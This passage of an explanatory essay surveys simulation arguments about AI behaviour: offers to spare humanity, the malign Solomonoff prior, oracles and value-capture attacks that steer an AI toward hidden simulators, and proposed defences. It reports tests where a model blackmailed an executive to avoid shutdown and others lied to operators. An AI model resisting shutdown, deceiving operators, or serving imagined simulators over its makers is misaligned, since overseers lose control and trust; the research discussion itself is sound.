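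Other simulators could also exploit an AI that humans had persuaded by running many simulations. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that if an AI would hand over its universe to whoever simulated it most, many parties would compete to do so, until persuading it took about as many resources as they stood to gain. Matolcsi agreed that this makes his more ambitious plan, in which a survival-minded AI gives up nearly everything, unlikely to work. The objection matters less for the original offer, in which the AI expects to gain planets and humanity asks for only one.

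### When opposite incentives cancel

Blaise Pascal argued that even someone who thinks God unlikely to exist should bet on God, because the possible reward is so vast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* lists the many-gods objection among the classic challenges to this argument. Pascal considers only one god, but another might reward different beliefs. Denis Diderot noticed this problem, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's *pascals wager*.

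The difficulty comes partly from the infinite reward, because any chance of receiving it, however small, has infinite expected value. If one god offers eternal happiness to believers and another offers it to unbelievers, belief and unbelief both have infinite expected value, even if the first god is a million times more likely to exist. Some defenders give the "ecumenical" reply that one should still choose some god and hope it is the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two objections to this reply. The infinite reward might come from something other than a god, such as a pleasure machine that works for believers and unbelievers alike. There might also be what Michael Martin called a "perverse master", who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. Duncan (2018) argues in *The Many-Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that the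 objection fails in an ambitious form but succeeds in a more modest one.

Dr. Evil's brains serve the same purpose as perverse masters, but he has built them himself. The stakes in his case are finite, so the probability of each kind of simulator matters. Suppose an AI is 30 per cent confident that it has simulators who will give it ten planets for sparing humanity. It also gives some credence to simulators who will give it ten planets for killing everyone, and the rest to base reality, where sparing humanity means giving up one planet.

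| Simulators who reward sparing | Simulators who reward killing | Base reality | Worth of sparing humanity, in planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 25% | 45% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.4 |

The AI should stop sparing humanity once its credence in the hostile simulators exceeds about 25.6 per cent. If both kinds of simulator offered 1,000 planets, the threshold would rise to 29.96 per cent. Larger rewards therefore make it harder for opposite incentives to cancel, because a slight difference in probability then outweighs the stakes in base reality. When the incentives cancel exactly, the AI's choice depends on the stakes in base reality, just as Dr. Evil's choice depended on the original's 10 when each side had one copy.

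An agent's ignorance about what its simulators want isn't evidence that opposite wants are equally common, so it doesn't justify assuming that the simulators balance. Weatherson made a similar point about Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup.

The objection is also weak when a threatener announces his terms. The PDF's truthful message tells Dr. Evil what will happen to Dup if he refuses, and nothing suggests that an unknown simulator will torture him for surrendering. An opposite incentive of equal weight exists only if someone has created it, as Dr. Evil does with his brains. The objection works better against a stranger who makes an extravagant claim, as in Pascal's mugging. If the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion, the chance that someone else would punish his target for giving in could well be as large.

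Many simulators would have no particular wish to see people die. For example, someone testing how quickly an AI could settle the galaxy would penalise it for sparing humanity only to the extent that doing so slowed it down. That penalty would offset another simulator's reward for sparing humanity far less than a reward for killing people would. The AI should therefore consider how much each simulator's aim depends on whether it spares humanity, as well as how many different aims there might be.

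### Why simulators would reward kindness

Nate Soares asks why anyone should expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might just as well reward it for achieving its own goals efficiently, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. He thinks wanting things to turn out well leads people to propose simulators who reward kindness.

Matolcsi answers that a young AI would ask who could be interested in this exact moment on Earth. He thinks the most likely simulators are the descendants of a species like ours, or AIs that replaced such a species. People who had controlled their AI would have at least as much reason to simulate the period as an AI that had escaped control. So if the AI is in a simulation, the chance that its simulators are friendly to humans should be at least as high as the chance that humans keep control of their AI. Matolcsi published his proposal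 partly so that a future AI could read it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such plans. He accepts that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that humans no longer stand out, but considers this unlikely.

A commenter asked why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't also reward simulated AIs for learning to want paperclips. Matolcsi replied that he and many other people would give up a galaxy in the worlds where humanity wins to keep the Earth in the worlds where it loses. Few AIs would give up so much for anything on Earth, because it has nothing they already want to protect. This is a reason to think rewards for sparing humans are more common than rewards for killing them.

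A rival bidder can compete with humanity without wanting anyone dead. Soares imagines an AI elsewhere that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser here turns its last planet into staples. Humanity is bidding for the same planet, so its offer must beat all such offers and be worth more to the paperclip maximiser than keeping the planet.

Another commenter argued that if AIs should be kind to humans in case humans are simulating them, people should also avoid offending a "Corvid-god", meaning simulators descended from crows. Matolcsi thought that people should be kind to animals anyway, but that the two cases differed. Some of the people running future simulations might remember fearing that an AI would kill their families, and wishing for a promise that could prevent it. No crow 50 million years ago made plans to protect crows in worlds where primates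 won. His answer gives human simulators a specific motive, which Soares's corkscrew enthusiasts lack. It doesn't show that human simulators are common, which depends on how often people control their AIs and then act on that motive.

### Three arguments for a cooperative AI

Several recent writers argue that an advanced AI should cooperate with people simply because it can't rule out being in a simulation. They don't rely on a promise from particular simulators, so they have to make assumptions about what simulators want.

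*The Simulation Gambit* assumes that any civilisation would test a superintelligent AI in simulations before releasing it, and would delete the versions that turned against people. Its author adds that the AI couldn't safely conspire with other AIs, because one of them might be a honeypot, a trap planted by the simulators. The post gives these payoffs:

| | The other AI cooperates | The other AI defects | The other AI is a honeypot |
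|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| Defect | 15 | 0 | −∞ |

Defecting gains 5 if the other AI is genuine, whatever that AI does. But if there is any chance of a honeypot, the expected value of defecting is minus infinity, so the author concludes that the AI will cooperate.

The infinite loss makes the argument vulnerable to the original many-gods objection. If there is any chance of a perverse tester who deletes AIs that cooperate, the expected value of cooperating is also minus infinity, and the table no longer favours either choice. A finite loss avoids this. If deletion counts as −1,000, the AI should cooperate when the chance of a honeypot is above about 0.5 per cent. If perverse testers are also possible, ordinary honeypots must be about half a percentage point more likely than perverse testers. That may well be true, since people who test an AI usually want it to behave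 well, but the argument then depends on an estimate of what testers want.

As evidence that AIs want to continue existing, the post cites tests in which one model tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down and others lied to their operators. These tests support the assumption about survival, but in them the models misbehaved instead of cooperating. The author presents no data that concern about simulations makes models cooperate, but offers three predictions:

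- By 2027, leading models will flag more than 15 per cent of their own high-stakes outputs as potentially misaligned when nobody is supervising them, up from about zero.
- The first AI with general human-level ability will mention uncertainty about simulations in its plans without prompting.
- In experiments with several AIs, the more capable ones will defect less.

The author would count the theory as refuted if models became more deceptive and more resistant to shutdown as they improved, without flagging more of their own outputs. The author also concedes that an AI might stop cooperating if it looked for signs of a simulation for centuries and found none.

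*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak* (2025) assumes that simulators reward powerful agents for being kind to weaker ones. The simulators might value justice for its own sake, or they might fear losing a conflict of their own and want to give the likely winner a reason for mercy. They would edit their subjects' minds so that false mathematics seemed true, so an AI could never be sure that humanity was bound to lose, even if it seemed to have proved this. The simulators would give an agent that passed the test resources in their own world. They would give one that failed less but would not punish it severely, because they might be undergoing a test themselves.

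The author admits that such tests would give an AI "not much evidence" that it was being tested, and calls this a remote possibility that the AI couldn't exclude. The author hopes the AI would spend a billionth of the universe on kindness just in case. With about 10^22 stars within reach, that would be 10 trillion stars.

Matolcsi doubted that an AI could work out whom to be kind to. The simulators might be crystal people who care about rocks, or they might want the AI to create new beings instead of protecting existing ones. The author suggested being kind to every weaker agent, since the universe has room for them all. This resembles the ecumenical reply to many gods, because one policy would satisfy many possible simulators. Matolcsi answered that there isn't enough room if we interpret "agent" and "existing" broadly. The author had also argued that evolution makes beings who love torture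 rare, but Matolcsi noted that beings in a world with different logic need not have evolved.

He thinks AIs should begin with a small group of trading partners that everyone would recognise as an obvious starting point. The group might be the winners of the AI race, human or not, in all the branches of history that have split from ours since the release of ChatGPT. The first trades would then be among parties whose aims are easiest to guess. The AIs could later extend their agreements to stranger and more distant beings.

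*Simulation Theology*, the worldview that Josef Habdank proposes in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, makes the most detailed assumptions about what simulators want. In this worldview, an all-knowing optimiser runs our universe to train a shared model of the human mind for work in base reality, using every human life as training data. An AI that killed, enslaved or homogenised people would spoil the data, and the optimiser might then intervene or shut down the simulation, destroying the AI. Habdank argues that believing this could restrain an AI, by analogy with research suggesting that belief in a watchful God restrains antisocial people. He proposes training models on this worldview and measuring whether they deceive less, but reports no results.

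A table in the paper lists ten elements of the worldview and explains why each is needed to make an AI behave well. That is a reason to want an AI to believe them, but it isn't evidence that they are true. The claim that humanity is the simulation's purpose is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the AI can't know what the optimiser is trying to achieve.

Habdank's main argument for putting humanity at the centre is that engineers train robots in simulations, so our world may exist to train its inhabitants. But engineers build those simulations to train artificial minds, so an AI that accepted the analogy could reasonably conclude that it was the trainee and that humans were part of its training environment. Habdank rules this out by assuming that the optimiser can use human minds, but not AIs, outside the simulation, because without that assumption an AI might try to take humanity's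 place.

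## Predictors and AI systems that could be moved by simulated worlds

A simulator can influence a paperclip maximiser by offering it planets. An AI that only makes forecasts would not respond to offers of planets or threats of torture, but simulators can still influence it if it assigns some probability to being in a simulation, because it then has to forecast what they will show it next. Simulators who can guess how it reasons can therefore change its forecasts without sending it a message, and so change the decisions of the people who rely on it.

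### An oracle that forecasts its simulators

Matolcsi illustrates the problem with a story. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict the most likely observable outcome of a decision. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. People ask the oracle how likely the President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war and if they give in. War looks better because the demands are unjust and, by any ordinary calculation, humanity would win.

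The oracle then considers that it might be in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations takes few resources, so there could be millions of such simulations for every real decision of this importance. Civilisations might run them to influence oracles in base reality. The oracle works out which civilisations are likely to do this, and finds that the aliens' values are more common among them than humanity's. Its simulators would therefore probably show it a disappointed President after a war and a satisfied one after a surrender, so it forecasts that surrendering will turn out better.

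Suppose the President in base reality would approve with probability 0.9 after a war and 0.2 after a surrender. Let *q* be the oracle's credence that it is in a simulation whose creators will show approval only after a surrender.

| *q* | Forecast of approval after war | Forecast of approval after surrender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.992 |

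The recommendation changes when *q* passes 0.41. Simulators who favour humanity would have the opposite effect, but the two groups would cancel out only if they were almost equally common. If the oracle is 99 per cent confident that it has simulators from one group or the other, those who favour the aliens need a lead of only 0.7 percentage points to change the recommendation.

The people affected may have good reason to disagree with the oracle. In the story, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. Even if its makers had it assume that everyone else exists too, the oracle could still conclude that it and the farmer are both in a simulation, because simulating the whole Earth takes few resources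 compared with the universe that such a decision can shape.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a similar concern about language models used to predict what someone would write in a hypothetical situation. A model that assigns a high probability to its training data having come from a simulation might predict that the simulators are about to alter the world. That probability might be high from the start, for instance because a future AI is running many simulations of the model. Users might also raise it by asking about something very unlikely. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being in a simulation, and users ask it to assume that a random number generator gave a particular one-in-a-million result. If simulators would arrange that result one time in ten, the probability of a simulation rises to 99 per cent.

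People could have a good reason to make such a request. A forecast can come true because people act on it, and a model might choose its forecasts based on this effect. To prevent this, users could commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number comes out a certain way, then ask the model to predict what happens in that case. According to the paper, this precaution can strengthen the model's suspicion that it is in a simulation.

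### Weighting programs by length

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that simulated agents could influence even an ideal predictor, one that follows the Solomonoff prior. This prior, described in the discussion of Pascal's mugging, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to specify it.

The prior treats each possible explanation of some data as a computer program that prints the data. Let *x* be the string of bits observed so far, *U* a universal computer (one that can run any program), and ℓ(*p*) the length of program *p* in bits. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the definition as

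*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum includes every program whose output on *U* begins with *x*. The probability that the next bit is 0 is *M*(*x*0)/*M*(*x*), where *x*0 means *x* followed by a 0.

Suppose the data so far are 0101, and only three programs print strings that begin this way.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 |
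| Print 0101, then only 1s | 13 | 1/8,192 | 1 |
| Print 01011 over and over | 14 | 1/16,384 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 16 : 2 : 1, so the probability of a 0 is 16/19, or 84 per cent. If a 0 comes next, the second and third programs drop out.

A real calculation would include infinitely many programs, and no computer can carry it out exactly, although one can approach the answer from below. The prior is attractive for its accuracy: *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if a computable process generates the data, the predictor will forecast well after enough observations. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program that simulates a universe for billions of years therefore counts as a simple explanation, and Christiano's argument depends on this.

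### How a simple universe could steer the prior

Imagine that people connect such a predictor to a camera and use its forecasts to make an important decision. The obvious program for the camera's data would contain the laws of physics, followed by directions for finding this camera among everything else in the universe. Those directions could be long. Christiano argued that a shorter program might produce the same data by a detour:

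1. Some very short programs run a universe with simple laws for a very long time, and intelligent life is likely to evolve in some of these universes.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple. They infer that anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior gives some weight to whatever a program reads out of their universe.
3. They work out the simplest ways to read a string of bits from their universe, and take control of the places where this would happen.
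4. They study other civilisations to learn where people use the prior for important decisions, and write out the data that those people are observing. Their universe then seems to predict well and keeps its weight while other programs drop out.
5. When a decision they care about arrives, they write out whatever would lead people to choose as they want.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument and compares the detour to a programming trick. In a version of Python where programmers must type every character of a command ten times, the shortest way to write a long program would be to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add one laborious command to run it. Any safety guarantees of the outer language would then no longer apply. Similarly, the shortest program for our camera's data might run another universe and let its inhabitants supply the data.

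Xu estimates that a suitable universe could take as little as 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to describe. It would use the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a simple rule. A few bytes would specify the rule, 8 bytes the starting pattern, and 2 bytes where to read the output. By contrast, the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes.

The inhabitants must still single out our camera from all the data they might imitate, but they can ignore some cases. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of the prior. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version that favours their universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the rest, they concentrate their influence by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or about 30 to 40 bits.

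An example with invented lengths shows how much depends on such guesses. Suppose the direct program takes 1,000 bits, while the detour takes 128 bits for the simple universe and another 900 to single out our camera, or 1,028 in total. The detour then has about four billionths of the direct program's weight. If it were 30 bits shorter, it would have four times the direct program's weight, and if it were 40 bits shorter, about 4,000 times. Nobody knows the real lengths nearly this accurately.

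Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats needs no instruction to start cheating. The program describes only a universe, and the inhabitants plan the cheating themselves. This is his reply to the objection that such a program should be longer than one that only predicts well.

Matolcsi thinks the Solomonoff prior adds little to the oracle story except a way to compare observers in an infinite universe. His simulators gain influence by running many simulations, while Christiano's may need only one if its universe and its location in that universe are easy to describe.

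In a review of Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy also argues that the danger extends beyond this prior to any AI that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which civilisations are likely to exist, and frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. Kosoy calls an AI with the last feature "cartesian".

Kosoy imagines wizards who summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but they don't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. The idea that simulators built the world around it would explain this, so the being sets out to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

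### Weighting observers by how hard they are to find

The same weighting of programs can also help someone judge who he is. Wei Dai proposed this in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. The rule, called UDASSA, combines the universal distribution (another name for the Solomonoff prior) with an "absolute self-selection assumption". It gives each moment of experience a weight of 2^(−(*u* + *l*)), where *u* is the number of bits needed to describe the universe and *l* the number to locate that moment within it.

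Dr. Evil and Dup live in the same universe, so only *l* differs between them. If locating Dup takes *d* more bits than locating Dr. Evil, the odds that the man reading the message is Dup are 2^(−*d*) to 1. He can refuse if these odds are below 1 to 10, which requires *d* to be above 3.3. If Dup is 10 bits easier to locate, the man reading the message should be 99.9 per cent confident that he is Dup. The rule therefore conflicts with Elga's INDIFFERENCE whenever one of two identical men is easier to locate.

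It gives little weight to a simulation on one of countless similar servers, started at no special time, because the directions for finding it would be long. A simulation next to a unique landmark gets much more weight. Shortening the directions by 20 bits adds as much weight as making a million copies. Matolcsi finds this part of the theory "very wacky", but quotes a friend who accepted it. The friend said that when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, it must have been good for our souls because it made us easier to locate.

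Simulations that take few resources to run can still dominate if there are enough of them. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a comparison by Dai, who imagines a civilisation that has colonised its universe and runs a trillion reconstructions of a planet like ours. That universe has the same laws as ours, and the civilisation evolved without any extra instructions, so describing one reconstruction may take about as many bits as describing the real planet. Together, the trillion reconstructions would then outweigh the real planet unless each took about 40 more bits to describe. This assumes that civilisations like ours often go on to run such simulations.

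UDASSA limits what a threatener can gain by naming a larger number of copies, because the weights of all the moments in a universe add up to no more than the weight of the universe itself. If the original Dr. Evil on the moon has a 2^(−100) share of that weight, his copies can outweigh him by at most about 10^30 to 1. The self-indication assumption (SIA) sets no such limit, but UDASSA's limit is still too high to protect Dr. Evil from most threats.

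*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) uses program lengths to revise Bostrom's simulation argument, which simply counts real and simulated people. According to the paper, nobody could simulate every physical event in their own past, so a simulation of their ancestors would have to take shortcuts. A simulated mind would differ in some details from a real one, even if the simulated person couldn't detect the difference. A rule based on description length could therefore weight the two minds differently.

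### Asking what is at stake

Matolcsi's remedy is to have the oracle weigh the stakes as well as the probabilities, as he does in his own bets. If the oracle is 99 per cent confident that it has simulators who favour the aliens, and the decision matters a million times more in base reality, then war gains 0.7 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 7,000, in base reality. It loses only 0.99 in the simulations, so the oracle now recommends war.

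The drawback is that the oracle needs to know what people value, so it is no longer just a predictor. Its makers may not be able to avoid this by asking only what will happen if it is in base reality. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes in discussing another problem, people can ask a model to assume that it has made certain observations, but not that some fact about the world holds, and a good simulation would provide the same observations as base reality.

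Giving an AI values also creates a new target for simulation-based attacks. *‘Value Capture’* describes an AI with two parts, a fixed value function and a superintelligent search process that looks for the highest-scoring output. A distant AI runs more copies of the search process than people on Earth will. It connects these copies to its own value function and deceives them into thinking they are connected to the one from Earth. The search process on Earth knows this could be happening and can't tell whether it is one of the copies. If it reasons about which function it is supposed to serve, it may decide to serve the distant AI's.

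The attack fails if the search process simply maximises the function it finds. A commenter asked why one distant AI should matter when many others might be making copies with different values. The author answered that unaligned AIs might tend to have similar values, or might agree on a function that served a mixture of them. These are large assumptions, but the example shows that programming an AI's values directly does not protect it if the AI tries to work out which values its programmers really gave it.

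### Charging for computing time

Another remedy is a prior that favours fast programs. Under Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, as *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes it, all data that take more than about *n* steps to compute have a total prior probability of 1/*n*. If a simple universe needs 10^60 steps to produce a civilisation and its output, that output has a prior probability of at most 10^(−60). This penalty of about 199 bits exceeds the 128 bits needed to describe Xu's universe.

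The penalty applies to our own universe too. Simulating it exactly would take an enormous number of steps, so the predictor would give the true laws of physics very little weight and rely on faster approximations. That may be acceptable if the approximations work, but they may contain reasoning of their own, and a fast reasoner can conclude that it is being simulated without simulating anyone itself. Kosoy therefore expects speed priors to have the same problem. Xu reports a related argument from Evan Hubinger, another AI researcher. A program can be fast overall because it quickly finds and runs a slower program, and the slower one may have enough time for manipulation.

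In the discussion of Wyeth's post, a commenter proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time. The total error of such a predictor can exceed that of the best program in the set by at most about that program's length in bits. Another commenter objected that this doesn't rule out a program that waits for an important moment to mislead people. A forecast that gives the true outcome a 1 per cent chance adds about 6.6 bits of error, so a limit of 1,000 bits allows about 150 such forecasts, and an agent that wanted to start a war might need only one.

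Xu also considers choosing the prior's programming language at random, using precise details of our history. Inhabitants of other universes would then find it hard to know whether the chosen language favoured them, and would lose most of the 30 to 40 bits they gained by being selective. This wouldn't stop those who could simulate our history exactly or coordinate with one another. A random choice could also go badly, since Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice of universal computer can make AIXI, an ideal agent that plans using Solomonoff's method, misbehave drastically.

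### Describing the world from outside

Kosoy thinks a reliable defence has to remove the cartesian feature. A cartesian AI's hypothesis must describe the world and include a bridge rule that specifies how events in the world produce the AI's observations. In the true hypothesis, this rule is long because it has to pick out one machine on one planet. Simulators can make the simulation hypothesis's bridge rule shorter by building the simulation around the AI and putting its observations where they are easy to read. The AI then gives the simulation hypothesis more weight, even if that hypothesis describes the rest of the world no better.

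Kosoy and Alexander Appel published an alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. Kosoy explains it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast. Each hypothesis describes the universe from outside, including which computations run in it. The AI looks for its own program among those computations instead of adding a bridge rule, so simulators gain nothing by making such a rule short. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the AI uses sets of probability distributions, as in Weatherson's account of Dr. Evil's uncertainty, and judges choices by the worst case. This lets it reason about a universe too complicated for it to model exactly.

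Under the theory, the AI has no reason to be surprised that it is itself, but it may still have other reasons to think it is being simulated. If its simulators exist and control things it values, they can still make it an offer. The theory also restricts what the AI can value. In its original form, running an additional computation can't make an outcome worse, so an AI that followed it could not object to a simulation of someone being tortured. This is a serious drawback in an AI meant to share human concerns. The theory is also a mathematical framework, not a method for training models.

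### Making simulated worlds count for less

Stuart Armstrong proposed changing what the AI values so that simulated worlds matter less to it. In his simplest version, the AI would promote human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. It could then ignore most simulators, but it would also treat even the clearest evidence of a simulation as a freak accident, and would behave incompetently if it was in one.

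Armstrong therefore suggests multiplying the value of each possible world by a realism factor *r*, which is close to 1 for a plausible world and much lower for a miraculous or obviously simulated one. If the AI's actions can't change *r*, this has the same effect as lowering the prior probability of simulated worlds, so a predictor could use this method too. He would also limit how valuable any outcome can be, so that extravagant promises can't outweigh a small *r*.

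If Dr. Evil gave equal credence to being the original and being Dup, he would refuse if *r* for the laboratory were below 0.1, because Dup's torture would then count for less than the original's 10. A low *r* protects his plan, but it doesn't make the torture hurt any less if he is Dup. Armstrong accepts that any such scheme has a real downside if we are in a simulation.

The scheme would also block offers that people want an AI to accept. Matolcsi proposes giving a simulated AI ten planets for sparing humanity. If the AI is 90 per cent confident that it is simulated, sparing humanity is worth a net 9*r* − 0.1 planets, so it will refuse if *r* is below about 0.011. Designers can't use this factor to make an AI ignore hostile simulators and still expect friendly ones to restrain it, unless *r* somehow distinguishes between them. They also have to define realism well enough that a careful simulator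 can't earn a high score. Armstrong thinks that a simulation detailed enough to earn one would contain people who matter as much as we do, which makes that failure less troubling.

### Doubts about the argument

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), doubts that the inhabitants of simple universes could do what Christiano describes. They live inside computer programs, and no program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so they can't simulate anyone using it and wouldn't know how to use their influence over it. They can study people who use a practical substitute, but those people want answers quickly and would favour fast programs, so a universe that takes billions of years to produce a civilisation would have little influence on them.

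Timing is also a problem. To decide what to write out, the inhabitants would simulate our world, including our predictor, which would be running their universe, including their simulation of us, and so on. Each layer runs more slowly than the one around it, so by the time their simulation showed someone reading their output, the real reading would be far in their past.

A commenter answered that people often influence a process without copying it. For example, one of ten expert advisers to a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without having a duplicate of it. The commenter also defended reasoning about an ideal predictor first and correcting for real limits afterwards. nostalgebraist replied that a small departure from an ideal sometimes has large effects, as when a theory of airflow leaves out the thin layer of air next to a wing and gets the main forces wrong. This reply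 seems fair, because the argument depends on universes that contain predictors that contain those same universes, and nobody has shown that it still holds when the predictors are only approximately ideal.

Another objection is that the inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe a program reads, or whether it records a signal as 0 or 1. Christiano answers that they could try many possibilities. Most attempts would fail, but most ways of reading our own universe also miss the camera. He thinks inhabitants trying to send a signal would match more of the possible readings than a camera built for another purpose would.

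Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought a good prior should give simulators exactly the weight they deserve. He changed his mind in part because Solomonoff induction assigns a low probability to running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Evidence that it is in a robot may therefore be improbable under its prior, which would favor hypotheses that give a special reason for it being there. He compares this to arguing that a god must take a personal interest in you because you could so easily have been a rock.

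Wyeth still doubts that the simulators would succeed. Their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes. The predictor's own universe should preferably be simple too, and the predictor must be able to reason about theirs. A predictor that passes many important moments without an intervention should also assign a lower probability to future ones, although it might learn this very slowly. Dai replies that simulators could end each simulation after intervening and start another from a point where nobody had yet intervened, so their share of the weight wouldn't have to fall. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

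One of his commenters suggested that an AI could protect itself by never responding to simulators, just as someone might refuse to give in to threats. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose a response, and that it would experience the simulators' influence as beliefs about the world. This reply seems right for a pure predictor, which only outputs predictions and faces no demand it could refuse. An agent that chooses a policy in advance, as under updateless decision theory (UDT), is better able to resist, but it still needs a prior to evaluate the policy.

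It is also unclear how far arguments about the Solomonoff prior apply to real systems. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, denies that there is any universal prior, although researchers have recently used the idea to help explain deep learning, as in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. But an approximation may lack the ideal's properties. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two common defences of the prior are in tension. One is that different versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate, and the other is that computers can approximate it, but the paper argues that the computable approximations do not always come to agree.

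*Malign Prior Arguments*, a list last edited in February 2026, includes ten posts on the question. In the title of one, Charlie Steiner calls the problem "not a big deal". Matolcsi also thinks it probably won't matter in the near future, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and risky to rely on for more ordinary reasons. But Christiano and Kosoy think a version of the problem applies to neural networks. A capable AI has to reason about worlds far too large to simulate, and it could reach the oracle's conclusion by argument alone. Developers could look for this by checking whether a model's forecasts change when it reasons about who might be simulating it, but none of these writers reports such a test.
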